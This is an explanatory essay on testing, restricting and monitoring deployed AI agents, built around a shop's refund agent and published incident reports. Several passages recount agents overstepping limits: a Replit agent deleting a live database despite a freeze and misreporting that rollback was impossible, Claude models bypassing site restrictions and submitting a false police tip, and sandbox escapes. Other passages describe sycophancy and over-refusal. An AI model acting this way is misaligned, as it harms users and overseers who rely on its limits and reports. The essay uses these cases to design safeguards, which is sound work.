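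In the third stage, the shop assigns each request at random to the agent or a clerk. Comparing the agent with last month's clerks would be misleading if, say, refund requests become harder after Christmas. Reviewers should grade both groups by the same criteria without knowing who handled each case. If clerks make mistakes in 1% of cases and the agent in 0.5%, the shop needs about 4,700 requests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which takes five days with an even split. Detecting a difference between 0.5% and 0.4% would take about ten weeks.

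Before the comparison, the shop should decide how much worse than the clerks the agent may be on each kind of failure. If the results show that the agent exceeds that margin, the shop should go back to giving it a smaller share of requests. It should give the agent all the requests only if the whole confidence interval for the difference is within the margin. A result of "not significantly different" isn't enough, because a small sample could hide a large difference. The comparison also has to last long enough for complaints and disputed card payments to arrive. Otherwise, an agent that wrongly refuses refunds will appear to save the shop money.

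## How to limit the damage a wrong action can do

An agent can pass every stage of a careful release and still make eight medium-severity mistakes a day, because the shop's limit allows four in every 1,000 requests. Most teams accept that some actions will be wrong and design the system to catch errors, keep them small or make them easy to undo.

The 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed use several kinds of restriction. Each has a cost and still lets some errors through.

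### Fixed workflows and step limits

Sixteen of the 20 teams use structured workflows, where developers set the order of the tasks instead of letting the agent plan it. The insurance agent, for example, always looks up the patient's coverage, then checks whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each task but can't change their order.

The shop could have ordinary code read the order and fetch the policy before it calls the model. The model then couldn't skip the policy, and testers would have fewer routes to cover. But a workflow like this handles only the cases its developers foresaw. If it has no step that looks up earlier messages, for example, the agent can only guess at the complaint from day 33 or hand the case over.

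One team restricted its agent even further, mainly to make it faster. It built a database of request types and the tool calls each needs. The software finds the type most similar to a new request and runs the prepared calls, which takes a small fraction of the time it would take to reason from scratch. The agent can't improvise a harmful action, but the software could still choose the wrong type, such as matching a message about a cracked kettle to the entry for a late delivery.

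Most deployed agents also work in short stretches. Of the 60 developers who answered the question, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. Because the sample is small, the true share for at most ten steps could be anywhere from about 56% to 79%. Some teams set a hard limit on steps or model calls, usually by rule of thumb.

A limit on the number of steps in a run stops an agent that is stuck in a loop and leaves less room for errors to accumulate. It doesn't limit the damage a single step can do, such as deleting a database. It can also end a run after the agent has made a £40 payment but before it has sent the email that should follow. The harness then has to pass the case to a clerk with a list of what the agent has already done, or the clerk may make the payment again.

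### Read-only access, sandboxes and permissions

Six of the 20 teams let their agents read but not change anything. One of these agents diagnoses faults in a company's live computer systems, writes a bug report and proposes a plan, which engineers then carry out. A read-only agent would save the shop only the time spent looking things up, because a clerk would still have to pay each refund.

Read-only access prevents wrong changes but not wrong disclosures. For example, an agent that can read every order and reply to customers can reveal one customer's address to another. In the survey, 69% of deployed agents retrieved confidential or sensitive data.

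Three teams use sandboxes. A code migration agent, for example, makes its changes in a copy of the real system, and software verifies them before they reach the live version. Mistakes inside the copy waste little more than computing time. But somebody has to keep the copy up to date, and the team needs a reliable test of which changes can go live. A copy of the shop's ledger would show how much the agent pays a customer, but not whether the customer deserved the payment.

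Pan, Hong and Xie cite recent security tests in which agents affected real systems by breaking out of their sandboxes or using a network connection that was still open. A sandbox should therefore have no route to the internet and no passwords that work outside it.

A restricted interface puts a layer of ordinary code between the agent and the live system. One interviewed team wrapped its production tools this way, so its agent sees only that layer. How much this helps depends on what the layer accepts. In the kettle refund, the model chose both the amount and the card. If the shop replaces that payment tool with one that accepts only an order number and looks up the price and the original card itself, the agent can no longer overpay or send money to a stranger's card, whatever the model generates. The tool can also attach the same identifier to every attempt at one refund, so that the payment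 service ignores a repeat after a timeout.

The new tool can't check whether a kettle is cracked, so undeserved refunds still get through. It also can't refund one of two kettles on the same order, so the shop has to write another function for that or leave it to a clerk.

Permissions determine which data and functions the agent may use. Pan, Hong and Xie recommend restricting an agent's authority as one would for an untrusted service account (a login that belongs to a program). In the shop, the harness could attach the verified customer's identity to every database query, so the agent can read only that customer's orders. Such rules take work to write and maintain, and inconsistencies between systems can make them ineffective, as happened to the team whose agent got around its user's access rights.

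The shop can also cap total refunds. If they normally come to about £5,000 an hour, the payment service could stop paying at £10,000 until a manager restarts it. A fault that made the agent approve every request could then cost no more than £10,000 before a person looked at it. On an unusually busy day, genuine customers would have to wait for their refunds.

### Dry runs and rollback

In a dry run, a tool reports what an action would do without doing it. For example, a database tool might report that a command would delete 2,400 customer records. If the task concerns one customer, a simple program can block the command based on that number. A dry run requires an extra call for each action, and it helps only if a program or a person checks the report.

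Rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, works well for code but is riskier for a shop's ledger. Restoring last night's version also erases the record of this morning's valid refunds, and the agent may then pay them again. The shop is better off logging how to reverse each change, so that staff can undo one mistake without changing anything else.

Nobody can unsend an email, and a payment may be impossible to recover, so the shop can delay both. If it holds each refund for an hour, a check that finds a mistake within that time can still cancel the refund. Customers would barely notice, since card refunds often take days to arrive.

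### Why instructions in the prompt are not enough

A developer can state any of these limits in a sentence in the prompt, which takes much less work than writing software to enforce it, but the model can still violate it.

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a platform for writing and hosting software. According to his posts on X, he had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent ran a command that deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him that a rollback was impossible, but when he tried one, it worked.

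The freeze was only a written instruction, and the agent still had access to delete the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced changes including automatic separation of development databases from live ones and a mode in which the agent can only plan and discuss. The recovery depended on a backup that the deletion hadn't touched, so backups should be kept where the agent can't write. People should also test backups themselves instead of asking the agent whether they work.

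Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes more varied cases. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. They also used link-shortening services to get past limits in the tool that fetches web pages. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic judges that the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

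Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes most of this behaviour to "persistence". When Claude can't complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping". In one case, a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before it submitted them. In another, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip ended up in the site's spam and never reached the police.

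A browser tool that could fill in forms but not submit them would probably have prevented both submissions. The shortened links show that software limits can fail too. A tool that blocks forbidden sites by looking only at the requested address can miss a shortened link, which has a different address but leads to the same page. The tool has to check where each link ends up, and allowing only the few sites the agent needs is safer still.

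Anthropic is modifying its training to make such behaviour less likely. It has also cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026) in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Cutting access protects live websites however the model behaves, but it also makes the tests less like real use.

A handful of incidents can't show how often agents break rules unless we also know the number of runs in which they could have. Pan, Hong and Xie use such incidents only to classify causes. At the shop's volume, an agent that follows an instruction in 99.9% of runs still breaks it twice a day, and a fraudster can keep trying until it does, whereas a properly tested payment function refuses a stranger's card every time.

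Some teams nevertheless put many rules in the prompt. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 12% of deployed agents had prompts longer than 10,000 tokens, and the interviews suggest that such prompts grow as developers add guardrails, exceptions and policy constraints. Pan, Hong and Xie argue that an agent's operating procedure must become permissions and independent checks that the agent can't waive. For the shop, this means enforcing the rules on amounts, cards, deadlines and the identity check in code. The prompt can still cover questions that need judgement, such as whether what the customer describes counts as damage.

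### The price of human approval

A clerk can catch errors that no program recognises, such as a refund for a kettle that the customer obviously dropped. But at three minutes each, approving 2,000 refund decisions a day takes 100 hours, or about 14 clerks working seven hours each, and costs £4,000 at the earlier price of £2 per check.

The shop could instead have clerks approve only large refunds, or only cases that the system flags as uncertain. To compare these options, suppose the agent handles 2,000 requests a day and gets 1% of them wrong, which is 20 mistakes, and that 100 of the requests are for more than £300. A mistake costs £410 on average for those and £50 for the rest, so without any approval the shop loses £1,360 a day. Suppose also that clerks catch 60% of the mistakes in the cases they review.

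| What clerks approve | Daily time and cost | Mistakes that get through | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100 hours, £4,000 | 8 | £816 |
| Refunds above £300 | 5 hours, £200 | 19 or 20, nearly all small | £246 |
| The 10% flagged as uncertain, if they include 60% of the mistakes | 10 hours, £400 | About 13 | £490 |
| The 10% flagged as uncertain, if the flags are no better than chance | 10 hours, £400 | About 19 | £82 |

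Approving every action costs about five times what it saves here. It may still make sense in the first weeks, when the shop doesn't know the error rate, or if some of the mistakes are privacy breaches that cost £2,000 each. Restricting the agent's access is a cheaper way to prevent most of those breaches.

A threshold lets nearly all mistakes through, so it works only if they are small. Anyone who discovers it can repeatedly claim £290, so the shop also needs a limit per customer. If clerks approve only payments, they never see valid claims that the agent refused.

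Flags help only if the system can recognise its own mistakes. Most models in the Princeton study could barely do so on the airline tasks, so their flags would give results close to those in the last row of the table. Clerks should also check a random sample of the cases the system doesn't flag, as with a judge's scores.

If only money matters, a check is worth making when:

chance of a mistake × share of mistakes that clerks catch × cost of a mistake > cost of the check

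With a 1% chance of a mistake, a 60% catch rate and a £2 check, checking saves money on average only when a mistake would cost more than £333, so a threshold a little above £300 is about right for this agent. If the agent gets disputes wrong 5% of the time, clerks should check any dispute where a mistake would cost more than £67.

Approval also makes customers wait, which is acceptable for many agents. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 66% of deployments allowed response times of minutes or longer, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams have agents that can work in the background. Some process requests in hourly or overnight batches. But a voice agent can't pause a conversation until a clerk is free.

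The clerk's approval screen should show the price, the card and the delivery date straight from the database. If it shows only the agent's summary, the clerk can't tell when the agent has misread the order.

### A second agent as checker

A second agent could check every refund for much less than £2. If it missed 10% of the first agent's mistakes at random, only two of the 20 wrong decisions a day would get through.

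That calculation assumes the two agents fail independently. Agents built on the same model often don't, probably because they have the same training. If half of the mistakes come from something that misleads both agents, such as an odd date format, and the checker misses that entire half, eleven wrong decisions get through each day instead of two.

A checker helps more when it has information that the first agent lacked. Pan, Hong and Xie cite a theoretical result by Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) that a chain of agents with no new outside information can do no better than a single ideal decision-maker who knows everything the chain knows. Real models aren't ideal, so a second look at the same text may still find a careless mistake. But a checker that queries the order database and reads the customer's message instead of the first agent's summary can also find errors of fact. A model from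 another company probably shares fewer of the first model's weaknesses, though the shop would have to measure this on its own cases.

Adding layers of agents can also do harm. In other experiments that Pan, Hong and Xie describe, agents in some hierarchies broke authorisation rules more often as work passed through more levels of delegation, even when they completed more of the work.

### Who is responsible in a team of agents

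Agents that share a task may check less than one agent working alone. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote a program to select which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents.

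With all five Claude models tested, teams of agents caught fewer sepsis cases on average than single agents. The gap was about 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model, or 16 to 17 of the 28 sepsis patients in the test. For Sonnet 4.6 it was about one point. In a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Developers can't rely on a model's capability, or on its results in another task, to predict how a group of its agents will behave.

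Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data and notice the harm, and those that noticed it were less likely to try to fix it. Controlling statistically for these three behaviours reduced the average gap on the sepsis task from 24 points to four. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would give, partly because another Claude model labelled the behaviours and knew how each run had turned out. On the recommender task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

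Reviews didn't reliably help, whether they came from dedicated reviewers, other coders or the manager, and whether or not the reviewers were told to concentrate on safety. Making every coder responsible for safety didn't close the gap with single agents on the sepsis task either. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the whole program's safety, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements. Teams then matched single agents on the sepsis task and came within a few points of them on the recommender, except with Opus 4.6, where teams remained eight points behind.

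These were teams of Claude models with two incompatible goals, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about refunds. But the same problem could easily arise in the shop. If it splits the work among an order agent, a policy agent and a payment agent, each may do its own part correctly while none checks the customer's identity. One agent should be responsible for the whole refund and able to stop the payment. For a four-step task, the shop could also use just one agent.

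### Will human approval last?

The cost of approval is a reason to treat it as temporary. Suppose the agent's error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%. A £2 check is then worth paying for only if a mistake would cost more than £3,333, which is more than any refund in the shop's range. Reviewers also tend to miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer. Companies that approve actions only because they can't yet trust their agents will have good reason to stop once they can.

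Pan and colleagues suggest that human approval could last. They agree that people currently make up for weak evaluation and for agents' limited knowledge of the field, but they think human involvement may remain as a deliberate design principle, with agents supporting experts and working in short stretches between human decisions. Their evidence is what teams chose in 2025, when many agents could not have launched without a person checking them, so it doesn't show what the same teams would choose if their agents made a tenth as many mistakes.

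Some reasons to require approval have little to do with the agent's error rate. Even a faultless agent can't settle a case that the refund policy doesn't cover. Somebody also has to be responsible for the result, and Pan, Hong and Xie argue that companies should not treat the agent as the accountable control.

Human approval is worthwhile for actions that could cause very large losses, even when mistakes are extremely rare. If a command has a one in 100,000 chance of wrongly causing £1 million of damage, and a reviewer would catch 60% of such mistakes, each check costs £2 and prevents an average loss of £6. The shop may well stop having a person approve £40 refunds within a few years, but a person should still approve any command that deletes customer records.

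## How to detect failures after release

Even with restricted tools and clerks approving the riskiest actions, some of the refund agent's errors will reach customers. These errors are harder to find than faults in an ordinary program, which often crashes or returns an error code when it fails. An agent that has read last year's refund policy will refuse a valid claim in a polite, well-written email. The run ends normally and every tool call succeeds, so a shop that monitors only crashes and delays will miss the error.

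Faults in the harness can be just as hard to notice. One fault in OpenAI's coding agent Codex could make it run commands with different settings from those in the user's own terminal, with no obvious error messages. OpenAI released the faulty version on 1 October 2025. Fitch, a software developer, traced the fault and reported its cause the following January.

The shop may also learn the true outcome late. If a fault affects 1% of 2,000 daily requests and the first disputed card payments take 45 days to arrive, the agent will have mishandled 900 requests before the shop hears of it. Delays also make recent work look better than it is, because customers have had less time to complain about last week's refunds than about last month's. The shop should compare refunds at the same age, for example by counting only complaints made within 14 days of each decision.

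### Records and early signals

The shop can't investigate a failure unless it has recorded the run. Pan, Hong and Xie recommend a log that links each task to the system's configuration, the information the agent retrieved, the tools it used, the permissions it had, any human intervention and the effects outside the system. For the refund agent, the configuration includes the versions of the model, prompt, tools and policy. Without a record of these versions, the shop can't tell whether errors began after a particular change. The log will contain customers' addresses, so the shop should restrict who can read it while keeping enough detail to reconstruct a run.

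Some signals are available well before the true outcome is known. They include complaints, second messages about the same order, decisions that clerks reverse, hand-overs to staff, and the cost or length of a run. All of them need interpretation. If refunds start taking nine steps instead of four, a tool may be failing. A drop in hand-overs could mean that the agent has improved, or that it no longer recognises cases the policy doesn't cover. Customers rarely complain about receiving money they weren't owed, so the shop should also watch the share of requests that the agent approves.

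A new model can change these signals without changing quality. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) reports that successive Claude Opus and GPT models used different patterns of commands in the same harness, and links these differences to more compressed records. After an upgrade, the shop has to work out again what a normal run looks like.

### How long a sample takes to reveal a fault

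Some errors produce no signal, so experts will find them only by reviewing a random sample of runs. If they review 5% of the shop's 2,000 daily requests, they see 100 runs a day. As in the tests before release, they need 2,995 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one run in 1,000. That takes about 30 days, during which the agent makes about 60 of these errors. If reviewers recognise only 60% of the faulty runs they see, they need about 50 days to have the same chance of catching the fault.

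The shop can find many faults sooner by reviewing more of the cases where errors are likely or expensive, such as disputes and large refunds. Suppose these risky cases make up 10% of requests but 80% of the faulty runs. The experts still review 100 runs a day, but they take 80 from the 200 risky requests and 20 from the 1,800 ordinary ones. This gives them a 95% chance of seeing the fault within five days instead of 30. If the shop has guessed wrong about where the errors are, and the fault affects only ordinary requests, they would need about 135 days to have the same chance.

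A sample like this exaggerates the overall error rate, because it contains too many risky cases. To correct for this, the shop multiplies the errors in each group by the number of runs that each reviewed run represents. A month's results might look like this:

| Group | Runs | Reviewed | Errors found | Runs represented by each review | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 6,000 | 2,400 | 48 | 2.5 | 120 |
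| Ordinary | 54,000 | 600 | 3 | 90 | 270 |

The experts found 51 errors in 3,000 reviews, or 1.7%. The corrected estimate is 390 errors in 60,000 runs, or 0.65%. The correction requires choosing cases at random within each group. If reviewers pick whichever cases look interesting, nobody knows how many runs each case represents.

Faster detection makes the estimate of the error rate somewhat less precise. With only three errors among the ordinary runs, the true overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 1.5%. A simple random sample of 3,000 runs would have narrowed that range to about 0.4% to 1%. A team that needs both an early warning and a precise error rate may need to review more runs.

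### Telling a change from chance

Suppose a shop normally gets 40 complaints a day about refunds. Chance alone often moves that number by about six, so the shop might investigate any day with 60 or more. This rule catches a sudden breakdown but can be slow to catch a small, lasting fault. If a fault adds six complaints a day, the shop will wait more than a month on average for a day with 60 or more.

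A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which keeps a running total, is quicker. Each day the shop subtracts 43 from the number of complaints and adds the result to the total, resetting the total to zero if it goes negative. The shop investigates when the total reaches 30. At 46 complaints a day, that takes about ten days on average, while an unchanged agent would cause a false alarm less than once a year. These figures assume that complaints arrive independently, but real complaints cluster around sales and faulty batches of kettles, so the shop should set its limits from its own past counts.

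The shop can also run a fixed set of test cases every day against a copy of the ledger. Pan, Hong and Xie list errors on such "sentinel" cases as one sign of drift, a change over time in a system's inputs or in how it handles them. Because the cases stay the same, a lower score suggests that the agent or something it depends on has changed. If the score holds steady while complaints rise, customers have probably started sending different kinds of request. At 30p a run, 200 cases would cost the shop £60 a day.

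### Turning a failure into a permanent test

Once an expert has confirmed a failure, developers can recreate it from the log, agree on the right outcome and keep it as a test for every later version. They should first check that the faulty version fails the test, because otherwise a pass from the corrected version is little evidence that the fault is fixed. Repeating the test with a few rewordings of the customer's message will show whether they have fixed the fault or only the agent's response to the original wording.

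A single test run isn't enough because the agent's outputs vary. If the agent mishandles a request in 30% of runs, one run has a 70% chance of missing the fault, while nine runs have only about a 4% chance of all missing it.

The shop should keep these tests apart from the golden set it uses to estimate the agent's success rate. The tests all come from past failures, so the agent's score on them could be much lower than its success rate with customers, or much higher after developers have worked on those failures for months.

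### Why evidence expires

A new model, prompt, tool or document can make earlier test results out of date, and the expected answers in the tests can become outdated too. If the shop shortens its refund window, an agent that follows the new policy will fail the affected refund cases in the golden set until somebody corrects the answers.

Some teams put off the problems that upgrades cause by running an old model alongside the newer one. Half of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed use more than one model, some because upgrades break their agents. These teams' prompts, harnesses and tests have become fitted to the old model's behaviour. The practice may not be common, since Pan and colleagues give only one example, a team whose agent recommends repairs to live computer systems. Teams that do this must also test and maintain two versions, and they can continue only as long as the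 provider offers the old model.

Harnesses change even faster than models. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) counted between 1.5 and 18 releases a week for five open-source coding harnesses. They then ran 35 successive releases of one harness, Qwen Code, on 50 programming tasks with the same model. Later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls but did not solve significantly more tasks. With only 50 tasks, the study could have missed a modest improvement, and its results may not hold for other harnesses.

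The researchers also traced some drops in quality to particular code changes, all of which had passed the project's automated checks. Changes to the code that communicates with the model or manages its context carried the most risk. Users usually blame the model for such drops, and a team that records only the model's version would have no way to tell that a code change was the cause.

### Regressions that the laboratories' tests missed

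A customer who keeps the same model and harness can still get worse results if the provider changes the servers that run the model. This happened at Anthropic in August 2025, when a routing error began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs (McAllister, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, 2025). On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests among servers made the error far more common, and two days later it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

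Two other faults overlapped with it. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other sometimes made the software discard the most probable token, depending on unrelated details such as whether engineers had turned on debugging tools.

Anthropic said its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes (quoted in Willison, *Anthropic*, 2025). A test that checks only the final result can miss such mistakes. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations where the faults appeared, and Anthropic had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes to its systems, according to McAllister. On its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users whose detailed reports helped it isolate the faults.

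Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who thought Anthropic was relying too much on evaluations and was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests. A unit test could have caught the discarded token, since it can check whether a function returns the most probable item in a list. But the test would have had to run on the same hardware and with the same settings as the live system, because the fault appeared only in some configurations.

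Claude Code got worse again in spring 2026, this time because of the harness. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes, and its tests failed differently on each:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to shorten long waits. Its tests had shown slightly worse results, which it considered an acceptable price. Users disagreed, and it reversed the change on 7 April.
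- On 26 March, it released a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude kept working while losing track of why it had made its earlier choices. Code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by staff all missed this. It happened only in resumed sessions, and an unrelated change hid it in most of the sessions where staff might have noticed.
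- On 16 April, it told the model to keep its text between tool calls to 25 words. Several weeks of testing had found no problem. A broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one test, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

InfoQ (2026) reports that one user, Stella Laurenzo, independently found a shift in Claude's behaviour by analysing detailed logs of 234,760 tool calls in 6,852 Claude Code session files.

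OpenAI had a less clear-cut case in autumn 2025, when users complained that Codex was getting worse but its main product metrics showed nothing wrong. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the Codex team found several small causes rather than one large one, including older hardware that did slightly worse and a bug that could make the model switch languages in the middle of an answer. The bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Accuracy also fell when the harness repeatedly summarised a long conversation to make room for more text. The investigation had over 100 user reports a day and a team that worked on nothing else for a week, but it didn't find the fault that Fitch reported in January.

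OpenAI's best-known regression was a version of GPT-4o, released in April 2025, that flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the standard evaluations looked good and that users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy, so more testing of the same kind would not have prevented the regression. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after finishing the release.

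The refund agent could pass a trial in the same way, because customers would like an agent that approved every refund. The other cases suggest that the shop should test conversations that customers resume days later, and have its staff try the same version that customers use, through the same servers. The shop should also give customers and clerks an easy way to report a bad decision, and attach each report to the recorded run.

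Published accounts probably make user reports look more effective than they are, because companies write these accounts about problems that users noticed and complained about loudly. Programmers can see when their code doesn't work, but a customer who receives a confident, incorrect refusal may believe it.

### What reliability engineering adds

Manufacturers have long had methods for learning from failures in the field, and Pan, Hong and Xie adapt several of them to AI systems. One is failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list how a system could fail, what would cause each failure, how they would notice and what would prevent or limit it. Part of the shop's list might look like this:

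| Failure | Possible cause | Early signal | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent applies last year's policy | An old document is still in the search index | Clerks reverse more refusals | Remove replaced documents and test dates around the deadline |
| The agent pays twice | The payment service times out | More tool errors and longer runs | Give every refund a single identifier |
| The agent announces a refund it never made | It misreads an error message as a success | An email has no matching ledger entry | Send the email only after the ledger confirms the payment |

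The list helps the shop choose its signals before release. It can include only failures that somebody has thought of, so the shop still needs random reviews.

Engineers also use a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS), in which they record every failure in a standard form, find its cause, correct it and check whether the failure returns. That check can take as long as finding the fault did. After correcting an error that affected one run in 1,000, the shop would again need 2,995 random reviews without a recurrence to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen. The permanent test is quicker, but it covers only the cases it contains.

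If the corrections work, failures become rarer, which engineers call reliability growth. To measure it, the shop must record exposure, meaning how much the system was used. Suppose the shop finds eight wrong payments among 30,000 requests in October and 12 among 60,000 in November. The failure rate fell from 0.27 to 0.20 per 1,000 requests, even though the number of failures rose.

Pan, Hong and Xie show how much distance driven matters when comparing disengagements, the occasions when a self-driving car leaves autonomous mode. In California tests from December 2017 to November 2019, Waymo had 224 disengagements and Zoox had 58, but Waymo's cars drove so much further that Zoox's rate per mile was about seven times as high.

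Pan, Hong and Xie then looked for reliability growth. Disengagements per mile fell by about 7% a month at Cruise and 14% at Pony AI. Waymo's rate appeared to fall by about 2% a month, but its monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would if disengagements were independent. After allowing for this extra variation, they could not distinguish the fall from chance, and they conclude that it is more honest to keep monitoring than to report progress.

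### Where the analogy strains

Pan, Hong and Xie found no public collection of records that links agents' failures in real use to the amount of use, the software versions and the corrections made over time. Most experiments on agent failures use simulated tasks or faults that the researchers inserted. Pan, Hong and Xie therefore recommend controls on information, memory and actions as sound practice, but don't claim to know how much these controls reduce failures in real use.

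Repairing an agent is also more likely to have side effects than repairing most machines. Pan, Hong and Xie count retraining, revising a policy and tightening a permission as repairs, but retraining can change how an agent handles requests unrelated to the original fault. Agents that modify themselves add to the problem, because a change can raise their scores while damaging an ability they already had. Pan, Hong and Xie would treat every such change as a new version, test it independently and require a person's approval if the consequences could be serious.

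Frequent upgrades may also leave too little time to measure growth. At the shop's limit of one severe failure in 10,000 requests, the agent would have about 18 in three months. If it had nine in the next three months, its failures would have halved, but a difference this large would appear about one time in eight even if nothing had changed. A shop that replaces its model every three months might never collect enough failures to tell whether its corrections are working.

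The most serious difference is that many of an agent's failures go unrecorded. A car's log shows when a driver takes over, though Pan, Hong and Xie acknowledge that it can miss dangerous driving that didn't lead to a takeover. When an agent wrongly refuses a request, the run looks like any other completed run until somebody reviews it. If the shop doubles its reviews, it will therefore probably record more failures even if the agent is making fewer. The shop should estimate the failure rate from randomly selected runs, with the weighting described above, and use complaints and incident reports mainly to find causes.
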